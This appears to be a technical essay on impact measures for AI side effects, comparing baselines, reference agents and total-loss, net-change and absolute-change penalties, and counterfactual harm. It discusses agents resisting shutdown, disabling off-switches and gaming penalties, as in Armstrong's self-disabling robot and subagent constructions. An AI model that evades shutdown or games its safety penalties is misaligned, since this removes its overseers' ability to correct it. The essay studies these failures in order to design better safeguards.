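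Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding completed states. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. Second, many tasks are never completed and instead accumulate reward along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, in which the agent may undo anything except the consequences of the goal state. This requires both a goal state and a correct graph. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem. The third objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because rewarding completed states would replace one safety problem with another.

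### Reference policies and people on their own

For some tasks, doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because under the stepwise baseline the car crashes anyway. Following the road would be a better reference policy, but such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. Experts could write a safe policy by hand for each job, but this takes time and isn't always possible. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy that captures what normally happens, and measuring the agent against that.

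A random policy is an easy baseline to define, and the bystander experiments of Yang and colleagues use one. But random behaviour can do harm. Suppose a robot moving at random would block Mara's workshop half the time. Her expected reachability for the workshop in the baseline is then 0.45 instead of 0.9. A robot that always blocks the door is penalised for only half of the real loss, and one that stays out of her way appears to have increased her options.

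If the options are Mara's, it also seems natural to compare her present situation with what she could do without the AI. The result depends on whether we suppose that the AI never arrived or that it disappears today. Suppose Mara gave up her key to the workshop when the robot began opening the door for her. If the robot had never arrived, she would still have the key and her score for the workshop would be 0.9. If it disappeared today, her score would be 0. A robot that lets her in only when it suits the robot has therefore reduced her options by the first baseline and increased them by the second. The second baseline rewards making people dependent, while the first becomes more speculative every year, because nobody knows what system her employer would have bought instead or whether she would still work there.

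As Vika explains in the same discussion, comparing an agent's action with doing nothing avoids penalising the agent for harm it didn't cause. If Mara locks herself out while the robot watches, the robot's impact is zero.

### Rewarding only what a reference agent could also do

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues contains the most precise treatment of interference. Their agent earns a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete. Each future task is to reach one particular state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and a goal N steps away is worth γ^N. By itself, this bonus encourages interference. In the sushi restaurant, the agent can't do any future task involving the sushi once the customer has eaten it, and with this bonus it interfered in every episode.

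To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary *reference agent*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Work out the state the world would have reached by now under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing from the start.
2. Simulate two agents pursuing the same future goal, the real one from the present state and the reference agent from the baseline state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other.
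3. Give the real agent its bonus only when both have arrived.

If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent N′, then

bonus for one future task = expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

With γ = 0.9, an agent that could reach a goal in 3 steps while the reference agent needs 5 receives a reward of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, rather than 0.9³, or 0.73, so it gains nothing from being faster. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline world, the reference agent never reaches a goal that involves sushi. That goal is then worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the agent no longer has an incentive to save the dish. If the agent breaks a vase that is whole in the baseline world, it still loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase.

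Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as one that exists when, with the task reward set to zero, some other policy earns more from the starting state than the baseline policy does. They prove that their bonus creates no such incentive if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result, and the designer has supplied the baseline policy. No policy can earn more than γ^N′ for a goal, because max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^N′.

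The last step fails when chance plays a part, because two runs of the same policy can then end differently. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a visitor who has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. Consider one future task that needs the vase, and ignore delay. If the agent stands still, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in its run and, independently, with the same probability in the reference agent's run, so the expected bonus is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent guards the vase, the vase always survives in its run and the expected bonus rises to 0.9, so the agent gains 0.09 by interfering. If both runs use the same random events, the vase breaks in both or in neither, and standing still also earns 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues favour this solution but say it is unclear how to implement it outside a simulation, where nobody can replay the visitor's actions.

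Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories. In a chaotic world, any alternative history soon differs from the real one in countless ways, so an agent that compares histories is penalised heavily for every ordinary movement. An agent that compares probabilities is penalised only if it changes how likely the outcomes are. But such an agent could keep the visitor out and then break the vase itself one time in ten without penalty, because the probabilities for the vase would be exactly as they were.

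In the experiment, the reference agent reduced interference in the sushi restaurant from once per episode to zero with exact calculation, and from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05 with a small neural network estimating the values. In deterministic worlds, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acted baseline, so it also encourages offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues again rely on the task reward to address this.

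### Gaming the comparison

An agent can also lower its penalty by changing what the measure records while still doing what it wanted. Armstrong works through two ways to do this in a grid world in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A red button represents power, and the robot is penalised whenever it could press the red button sooner than it could have from its starting position, where it would still be if it had never acted. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, and a long winding corridor avoids it.

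With γ = 0.9 and a start eight steps from the red button, the robot's ability to press it begins at 0.9⁸, or 0.43. One step from the button, that ability is 0.9, so the impact is 0.47. If the penalty weight is high, the robot takes the longer route.

Now suppose the robot can disable its own ability to turn towards the red button. It can then walk down the short corridor without a penalty, because it can't get to the button quickly from there. It never wanted to press the button, so it has given up only choices that it would not have made. The robot will disable itself if this reduces its reward by less than the detour would. This makes the agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up reward now to take choices away from its later self. A consistent agent has no reason to do this, because its later self will choose by the same standard. The problem comes from scoring the agent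 by the best it could do later, and it arises with all three of the main baselines.

The other method is for the robot to build a second robot from parts lying nearby and send it down the short corridor. When the second robot is next to the red button, the first is still eight steps away, so its own ability is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero. This works only if the first robot gives up control. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the first could have the red button pressed in one step, and its measured ability would rise.

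Adding the second robot's abilities to the score would require defining what an agent is. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could do the same job, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could have chosen to do instead.

The trick works against penalties on gaining ability but not against penalties on losing it. If the first robot has to give its own legs to the second, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty for the loss. It can avoid that penalty only by keeping the second robot obedient, so that it can still get the button pressed. Armstrong concludes that a second agent largely neutralises attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit power, but weakens relative reachability, which was meant to preserve options, much less.

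The result is worse with the stepwise baseline. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing for ever, which by definition incurs no penalty. Only building the second robot could incur a penalty, and the first avoids that by programming the second to wait two turns before acting freely.

### When the options belong to other people

If the measure scores Mara's options, the robot can't reduce its penalty by disabling itself. Her workshop is still blocked even if the robot can no longer turn left. If she relied on the robot to fetch her tools, disabling it reduces her options further, and a penalty on her losses would include that too.

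Whether a robot can avoid the penalty by building a second robot depends on the baseline. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* finds that with the never-acted baseline, a second agent makes no difference to measures that aren't defined by the first agent's own abilities. Mara's access to the workshop is such a measure, since it falls by the same amount whichever robot blocks the door. With the plain stepwise baseline, the first agent can use a second to avoid the penalty under every measure, including one based on Mara's options. Inaction rollouts help here, because the first robot is penalised when it builds the second for any damage it can foresee the second causing.

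The second agent could also be a person. If the robot persuades a colleague to store boxes in front of Mara's door, and the colleague carries them there some steps later, the blocked door counts under the plain stepwise baseline as something that would have happened anyway.

A subtler version exploits the assumption that people act perfectly. Armstrong's second robot can be programmed to cooperate only while the first robot pursues the red button in the best possible way, and to do as it likes otherwise. A robot could treat Mara the same way, clearing her path only while she takes the shortest route to the workshop. Her reachability score would stay at 0.9 because it assumes the best policy, but Mara actually stops to talk to someone on the way, so she would find the door blocked. A score based on how she actually behaves, such as Heitzig and Potham's, would reflect most of this loss.

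Interference, offsetting and delay all remain problems, because they come from the baseline, whichever agents' options the measure counts. Protecting other people's options also makes the reference-agent method harder to apply, because Mara and her colleagues become part of the environment, and the proof would hold only if their behaviour were as predictable as the conveyor belt's.

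## How do total loss, net change and absolute change differ?

Ann and Ben share a workshop, and each has four possible tasks there. A robot has orders to build a ramp to the pottery room, which Ann can't enter because she uses a wheelchair. The robot cuts up the last plank to make the ramp. Ann can no longer build the shelf she planned, but she can now do four kinds of pottery. Ben loses two tasks, a bench and a bird table, and gains none because he doesn't do pottery.

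Give a task a value of 1 if the person can do it and 0 if not. Let "before" be its value in the baseline and "after" its value once the ramp is in place. Summing over both people and all their tasks gives

total loss = sum of max(before − after, 0) = 1 + 2 = 3

net change = sum of (after − before) = 4 − 3 = +1

absolute change = sum of |after − before| = 4 + 3 = 7

A designer subtracts total loss or absolute change from the robot's reward but adds net change, because a positive net change is an improvement. Total loss is always half the difference between absolute change and net change. In this example, it is (7 − 1) / 2 = 3.

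All three formulas exaggerate the importance of the plank because they count each task separately. Ann and Ben have lost three options (a shelf, a bench and a bird table), but the plank was long enough to make only one of them.

Suppose the robot earns 10 units of reward for the plank ramp. It could also weld a ramp from scrap metal and leave the plank alone, but the extra work would reduce its reward to 7. Ann gains the same four tasks from either ramp. With a weight of 2 on each measure, the robot's total reward is as follows.

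| Measure | Plank ramp | Scrap-metal ramp | No ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 0 |
| Net change | 10 + 2 = 12 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 0 |
| Absolute change | 10 − 14 = −4 | 7 − 8 = −1 | 0 |

The robot uses scrap metal when it is penalised for total loss or net change. It builds nothing when it is penalised for absolute change, because even the ramp that harms nobody changes four of Ann's options.

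### Where the published measures fall

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues put relative reachability and attainable utility into one family:

impact = sum over sources of value of w × f(value in the baseline − value now)

A source of value is a state to reach or a goal to pursue, and w is its weight. The function f determines how the difference d counts. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), so it measures total loss. Attainable utility preservation uses f(d) = |d|, so it measures absolute change. Using f(d) = d would give net change with its sign reversed. The choice of f is independent of the choice of what to value, so a designer could also penalise absolute change in reachability, or only reductions in attainable utility.

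Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use a bonus instead of a penalty, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In the expected-return version, the bonus is

sum over value functions of P(V) × V(final state)

where P(V) is the probability that V describes what somebody wants. The formula has no baseline, but the value of the starting state is the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting it would not change which final state is best, so the agent is in effect maximising net change since the start. The later score based on skills that people can still start works the same way. Losing one skill and gaining another that is equally likely to be needed leaves that score unchanged.

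Their "negative change" version replaces V(final state) with min(V(final state), V(starting state)). Because

min(after, before) = before − max(before − after, 0)

this bonus is a constant minus the total loss.

The constant matters if the agent can put off finishing. In the researchers' examples, somebody loses 1 unit of reward at every step, so the other agents' values are negative. The bonus is therefore negative too, and the agent receives it only when it stops. Even an agent that has harmed nobody may then prefer to carry on forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, it loses reward at every step and finishing is always possible. When these conditions don't hold, a designer could subtract the starting value from the negative-change bonus. A harmless agent would then receive 0 for finishing and have no reason to delay, but a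 harmful agent would still have one.

### Why count gains as impact?

A reader of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post by Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), asked why accidentally helping a set of goals should be as bad as accidentally hurting them. Turner and colleagues answer that people must remain able to correct the agent. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off gains abilities compared with the baseline, so only a penalty that counts gains discourages it.

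Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties for reductions only with penalties for absolute change, using both relative reachability and attainable utility. In their grid world, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables an off-switch. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for reductions disabled the switch, while agents penalised for absolute change left it alone. When the baseline was the starting state, all the agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

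The advantage of absolute change also depends on how the simulation represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the result does not hold in another grid world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. The choice of f made little difference in the sushi restaurant and the box world. With the rescued vase, counting gains encouraged offsetting. The researchers picked the best of eight penalty weights for each combination, so the results show how each penalty performs when well tuned.

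Even a penalty on absolute change fails to protect the off-switch if the agent looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues show this with a single extra goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives this goal a value of 250. Doing nothing now gives it 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than being shut down. An inaction rollout corrects this underestimate if it runs until the shutdown.

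### When a penalty on gains stops an AI from helping

The argument about shutdown concerns the agent's own abilities. If the measure covers people's abilities instead, a penalty on absolute change stops the AI from helping anyone, and can even reward it for withholding help. Suppose the robot welds the scrap-metal ramp and then locks the pottery room. Ann gains nothing, so the absolute change is 0 and the robot keeps its full reward of 7. If it left the door open, the penalty for Ann's gain would bring its total down to −1.

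In a later review of his own post, TurnTrout defends the penalty as a way to discourage agents from seeking power, which he considers the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. He argues that, unless its goals are malicious, an agent has a reason to hurt people only if doing so makes it better able to achieve its goals. Penalising gains in that ability should therefore remove the motive, without requiring any knowledge of human values. This is a good reason to count the robot's gains, but it doesn't apply to Ann's. A designer could use absolute change for the robot and total loss or net change for the people around it.

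In a comment on the post, Vika warned that penalising the agent's gains could "cripple" it by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The off-switch in the grid world could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should leave alone, or just an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent can't tell which from the grid world, and a penalty on gains discourages it from removing the switch in either case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still penalises absolute change, including gains, because this helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

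Lindner and colleagues object more broadly to measures that ignore whether a change is good or bad. They describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because the plant either stops or still risks producing toxic waste. If the AI found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, the penalty would discourage that too. Value functions can distinguish good changes from bad ones, but somebody has to specify those functions.

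### One agent's loss against other agents' gains

The choice between total loss and net change matters most when an action helps some agents and hurts others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a group of agents who take turns playing with a doll. Each enters the room at a different place, and each step towards the doll incurs a penalty of 1. The acting agent plays first and decides where to leave the doll. It moves the doll closer to most of the others under the expected-return bonus, but under the negative-change bonus it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would give one agent a longer walk.

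The result doesn't depend on how much the others would have gained, because the negative-change bonus excludes gains. An extra step for one agent therefore outweighs any number of steps saved by the rest. The example shows the best behaviour under each formula in one room, but not how often the two formulas would conflict elsewhere.

The same researchers ran larger experiments in Craft-World, their simulated workshop with a single factory key. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, fetch the key, make a box and leave. In one experiment, they work at the same time, and the second agent follows a fixed routine. The first learns to maximise its own reward plus the second agent's reward multiplied by the caring coefficient. This objective uses net change, and the coefficient sets how much weight the second agent's reward gets.

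| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest coefficients, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never make its box. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 more and the second loses 90 less, so returning it becomes worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. With coefficients above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. The first then loses 8 more and the second loses 8 less, so the total doesn't improve.

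In another experiment, the second agent arrives after the first has left. With a small coefficient, the first agent only returns the key. With larger coefficients, it also leaves the key near the door where the second agent will enter and carries extra materials to the factory, at an additional cost of 12. Above a certain coefficient, helping costs the first agent at least as much as it saves the second. An agent with the negative-change bonus would have no reason to raise the second agent's prospects above their starting level.

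Both experiments varied the coefficient rather than the formula, so they don't compare net change with total loss. They do show that giving the other agent a small weight can be effective, since about a ninetieth of the weight that the first agent gave itself was enough to prevent by far the largest loss.

The coefficients can also differ between people. In another example from the paper, which Alamdari and colleagues retell with names, an AI agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit. Alice loses 20 whenever someone tramples her flowers, and the AI loses 50 if it builds a fence. If Alice's coefficient is 1, the AI walks round the garden but doesn't build the fence, because it would lose more than the fence would save Alice. If her coefficient is 10, her loss counts as 200 and the AI builds the fence. Bob then has to walk further, and the calculation includes his loss, but Alice's gain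 outweighs it.

### Where gains may cancel losses

The formula max(before − after, 0) counts every gain as zero. If the designer adds several values before applying it, gains and losses within that sum offset each other. The ramp can therefore have three different losses, depending on when the designer applies the formula, and three different absolute changes, depending on when the designer takes the absolute value.

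| Gains and losses cancel | Loss | Absolute change | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 7 | +1 |
| Within each person | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Across both people | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the middle row, Ann has gained three tasks overall and Ben has lost two, so only Ben's loss remains. Net change is the same in every row because it has no cut. Adding first can reduce loss and absolute change but never increase them.

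The negative-change bonus of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues can produce any of these rows, because a value function may represent one possible goal, a whole person or several people together. Leaving aside the probabilities, the robot's bonus for the ramp falls by 3 with one value function per task, by 2 with one per person and by 0 with a single one for the whole workshop. Two designers using the same formula could therefore disagree about whether Ben has lost anything. The researchers warn that an agent may cause harm and then do "just enough good to counterbalance" it. For example, with one value function per person, the robot could bring its penalty to zero by giving Ben two new tasks that he never wanted.

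The designer can also cut off gains before or after adding up over time. Suppose the designer uses the stepwise baseline, and the robot first cuts the plank, which takes one task from Ann and two from Ben, and builds the ramp later. Even if gains can cancel losses within each person, the loss is now 3 instead of 2, because Ann's gain comes in a later step. Inaction rollouts don't solve this, because after cutting the plank, the robot would predict a workshop with no plank and no ramp. Lindner and colleagues compare such rollouts to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing.

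Suppose the robot borrows Ben's drill and returns it an hour later. With the stepwise baseline, the net change over both actions is 0, the total loss is 1 and the absolute change is 2. A penalty on absolute change in Ben's options penalises the robot as much for returning the drill as for taking it, which gives it a reason to keep the drill.

Krakovna and colleagues average each state's reachability over the whole rollout, compare that average with the baseline, and only then set any gains to zero. Suppose Ben's drill works this morning but will fail for good at noon. The robot takes it away for repair and brings it back at noon in working order. Ben's average ability to drill has gone up, so no loss is counted, although he couldn't do the job he had promised for eleven o'clock. Setting gains to zero at each moment, before averaging, would count the lost morning.

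The same applies to chance. Suppose Ben has four possible tasks, and the robot reorganises the shelves in a way that leaves him with either three or five, each with probability one half. The average is still four, so if we average first and then count only losses, the loss is 0. If we count only losses in each outcome and then average, the loss is 0.5, because he loses one task half the time. Value functions already average over future outcomes, so measures built on them cannot distinguish a certain but mediocre prospect from a gamble with the same average.

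### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the cut before averaging over chance. Let U be how well off a person is after an action, and U* how well off the same person would have been after some default action, such as no treatment. Then

harm = expected value of max(U* − U, 0)

benefit = expected value of max(U − U*, 0)

For any single outcome, U − U* is either a benefit or a harm, so it always equals the first maximum subtracted from the second. Averaging over all outcomes gives

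expected U − expected U* = benefit − harm

The net effect of an action is therefore its benefit minus its harm. Two actions can have the same net effect but different harms if their benefits differ by the same amount.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 out of 100 patients survive.

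| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but live (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived, but die (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 | 30 |

The figures for treatment 2 assume that it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would not. The two treatments are equal in net change. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived. A penalty on total loss matches the doctors' preference. A penalty on absolute change also favours treatment 1, with 30 changed lives against 50, but by itself it favours giving no treatment.

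The drawback is that harm is much harder to measure than net effect. A clinical trial can show that 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive, but not which treated patients would have survived without treatment. These rates alone are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 harmed patients in 100. Narrowing the range requires a causal model of how the treatment works. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can still calculate an upper bound on the harm.

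### Giving harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues don't propose to ignore benefits. They subtract an extra penalty for harm from the person's utility:

adjusted utility = U − λ × harm

λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. Because U already includes every loss once, each unit of harm must bring at least 1 + λ units of benefit to be worthwhile. With λ = 0, the agent maximises net change. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. If an improved treatment 2 cured 90 per cent and killed 10 per cent, it would score 0.9 − 0.05λ and beat treatment 1 as long as λ was below 2.

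Without the robot's own reward, the ramp scores 4 − 3(1 + λ), which is positive only if λ is below 1/3. If gains can cancel losses within each person, the ramp scores 3 − 2(1 + λ), which is positive only if λ is below 1/2.

Harm aversion differs from caution. Suppose Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the variance of her return unchanged. If it penalises variance heavily enough, it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant either makes the trade or multiplies the investment.

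Richens and colleagues present this as a success for harm aversion, but even a seemingly very protective weight λ on harm can permit a large gamble if the odds are good. Multiplying by 20 adds 1,900 dollars to the expected return and causes an expected harm of about 158 dollars, so the harm-averse assistant chooses it unless λ is about 12 or more. If Alice would have lost 100 dollars, she now loses 2,000.

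They also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Here harm means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the model, a lower dose could reduce harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement by only 2 per cent. They did not test the lower doses on patients, so the result depends on the model's accuracy.

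Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1 would work for the disease as described, without a causal model. But Richens and colleagues prove that no objective based only on actions and their observed results can avoid needless harm under all conditions. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as good an expected result and causes less harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem needs at least two alternatives to the default action, and a person who cares enough about outcomes that no action is best whatever the outcomes. Their adjusted utility avoids the problem for every positive λ, provided the agent has the correct causal model. The theorem gives no probability for the dangerous changes.

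Harm also depends on the default action, just as a lost option depends on the baseline. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* describes Alice deciding not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that he gets no clubs, she has only failed to benefit him. If she is a shop assistant and he has already paid, the default is that he gets them, and she has harmed him. With net change, a different default shifts every action's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

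A designer can also set a limit on harm instead of giving it a weight. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that helps experts make predictions. The system causes harm when an expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. The user chooses a maximum for the average harm, and the method looks for all the settings that keep it below that maximum. Cases where the system corrects an expert's mistake don't offset the harm.

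## Does penalising total loss forbid irreversible actions?

In one idealised case, a limit of zero on total loss forbids every irreversible action and nothing else. Practical impact measures differ from that case in several ways, most of which allow some irreversible actions. The short proof for the idealised case helps predict which irreversible actions they allow.

### The simplest case

A robot has to clear the papers out of Mara's office. It can carry them down to the cellar or shred them, so the papers have three possible states: in the office, in the cellar, or shredded. Mara can carry papers between the office and the cellar and can shred them, but she can't put shredded papers back together.

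The derivation below assumes that every action has one certain result, that delay doesn't matter, that every state counts, and that the baseline is the state just before the robot acts. It is original, but beyond these assumptions it needs only Krakovna and colleagues' definition of reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if Mara can get from state x to state y in any number of steps, and 0 otherwise. The robot's action changes the state from s to s′.

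Suppose Mara can't get from s′ back to s. Before the action, R(s; s) was 1 because she was already in s. After it, R(s′; s) is 0. She has lost access to at least s, so the total loss is above zero.

If she can get back to s, she can still reach every state she could reach before, so the total loss is zero.

A limit of zero total loss therefore forbids exactly the actions that Mara cannot undo. The robot may carry the papers to the cellar but may not shred them, because she could then no longer reach two of the three states, a loss of 2/3. Krakovna and colleagues note a corresponding result for the agent's own options, where relative reachability without discounting penalises only irreversible changes.

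Permitted actions also can't add up to an irreversible one. If Mara can undo each of the robot's last 50 actions, she can undo all 50 in reverse order. This no longer holds if the limit is above zero, because 50 actions that each remove 1 per cent of her states may together remove half of them.

The limit is stricter than it sounds because "undo" here means undo by Mara. If the robot sets down a 300-kilogram pallet that it can lift but Mara can't, the action is irreversible for her unless the robot moves the pallet when she asks. The robot's own position is also part of the state, so under a strict limit it couldn't cross the room unless Mara could send it back.

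### When subtracting gains makes no difference

Now suppose the designer scores what the robot itself can reach, with the other assumptions unchanged. The robot got from s to s′ by its own action, so it could already reach from s, by way of s′, anything it can reach from s′. Its set of reachable states therefore can't grow, and there are no gains. Net change is then total loss with a minus sign, absolute change equals total loss, and all three formulas rank the robot's actions in the same order.

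An irreversible action can give someone more options when they couldn't have made the change alone. Suppose Mara's papers are in a locked safe and nobody has the combination. At her request, the robot drills out the lock. Before the drilling, she could reach only the state in which the papers were locked in the safe. Now she can have them in the office, in the cellar or in the shredder, but she can't restore the intact safe. She has gained three of the four states and lost one, so the total loss is 1/4 and the net change is +1/2. A limit of zero on total loss forbids the drilling, although Mara asked for it and, in any ordinary sense, only gains from it.

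Discounting produces gains as well as losses, even for the agent's own options. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that steps from the corridor into the kitchen raises its score for the kitchen from 0.9 to 1. Its score for the corridor falls from 1 to 0.9, and its scores for the office and the workshop fall from 0.9 to 0.81.

Counting delay also makes a limit of zero forbid every change, however easily Mara could reverse it. Whenever anything changes, the old state is at least one step away, so its score falls from 1 to 0.9 or less. A designer who wants delay to count needs either a limit above zero or a penalty instead of a limit.

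### A penalty is a price

Most designers choose a penalty, because a ban rules out the omelette as well as the broken vase. A penalty makes an irreversible plan more expensive. The agent still prefers that plan when

reward of the irreversible plan > reward of the best harmless plan + penalty weight × total loss

Suppose the robot earns 50 for an empty office, minus 10 for the time if it carries the papers downstairs, and the penalty weight is 30. Shredding the papers causes a loss of 2/3, so the penalty is 30 × 2/3 = 20 and the robot nets 50 − 20 = 30. Carrying them nets 50 − 10 = 40, so the robot carries them. It would shred them only if the reward for shredding exceeded 40 + 20 = 60.

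If the cellar is full, however, the best harmless plan is to do nothing, which earns 0. The break-even reward drops to 20, and the robot shreds the papers, even though neither they nor the penalty weight has changed. The penalty protected the papers only while a harmless plan earned enough reward. A weight above 75 would protect them in both cases, but it would also stop the robot from doing any other job worth 50 or less with an equally large loss, including jobs that Mara wanted done. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent works, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for an irreversible action.

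Averaging over all states can make the penalty smaller for each further irreversible action. Suppose Mara owns ten vases, each either whole or broken, and nobody can mend them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, a loss of 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of what remains, a further loss of 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. With a penalty weight of 20, the robot's penalty is 10 for the first vase and about 0.02 for the last.

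A robot that has already broken nine vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the tenth, which may be the one Mara now cares about most. Relative reachability penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but in this example never more than twice as much. Scoring ten separate goals, one for keeping each vase whole, would fix this by penalising each broken vase equally.

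### The box test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents the standard small test for irreversible side effects, a box world that Krakovna and colleagues later used to compare their measures. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step, with a limit of 100 steps. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, but a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still push it back.

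The agent's reward ignores the box, but a hidden performance score deducts 5 if the box ends up against an unbroken wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this and similar tests. Both learned to earn the visible reward fairly well but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

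An agent under a strict ban scores lower than one with no protection. The agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement after either push, so a limit of zero total loss forbids both. It therefore never reaches the goal, and its score after 100 steps is −100. An agent that pushes the box into the corner on a ten-step route scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing may score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely.

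Krakovna conceded on AXRP that the starting state is unreachable partly because this world is so small. She still finds the case instructive, because irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall can no longer move away from it, and a box in a corner can't move at all.

An empty room of five by five squares shows how well a count of lost states captures those degrees. From an inner square, the agent can push the box to any of the 25 squares. Once the box is against a wall, it can only slide along that wall, which leaves 5 squares, and in a corner it has just 1. Pushing the box from an inner square to a wall therefore has a loss of 20/25 = 0.8, and pushing it into a corner has a loss of 24/25 = 0.96. Pushing it from one inner square to another has a loss of 0, because the agent can walk round and push it back.

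The count ranks the three outcomes correctly. But the hidden score deducts twice as much for the corner as for the wall, while by the count the corner is only a fifth worse, so no penalty weight reproduces both deductions. With a weight of 6.25, for example, the penalty is 5 for the wall and 6 for the corner. Whether a stuck box deserves twice the penalty depends on what people wanted to do with it, which they would have to specify.

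### Luck, cost and compensation

If chance affects the results of actions, R becomes the highest probability Mara can achieve of ever getting back. The proof still works, but zero total loss now requires that she be certain to succeed. If the robot dismantles her desk and she has a 95 per cent chance of reassembling it, the score for the old state falls by 0.05 and a strict limit forbids the action.

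Research on automated planning has separate terms for these cases. An action is *weakly* reversible if an attempt to undo it may succeed, and *strongly* reversible if the attempt succeeds whatever happens by chance. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) also considers the cost of undoing an action, and calls the action k-bounded reversible if someone can undo it at a cost of at most k. For weak reversibility, this cost is optimistic because it assumes the lowest-cost attempt that works. The paper argues that knowing only whether an action is reversible isn't always enough to judge its safety. With Mara's papers, for example, an undiscounted measure gives a loss of zero whether someone would have to carry one folder up from the cellar or ten thousand, because both are possible.

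A yes-or-no test can also be too harsh. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents can change course mid-task, sorts actions into four classes: those with no effect on the world, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that are permanent. Cancelling a hotel booking for a 5-euro fee is compensation. Strictly speaking, the state with the full bank balance is gone, so a limit of zero total loss forbids the booking just as it forbids deleting the only copy of a database. A penalty can be very different for the two actions.

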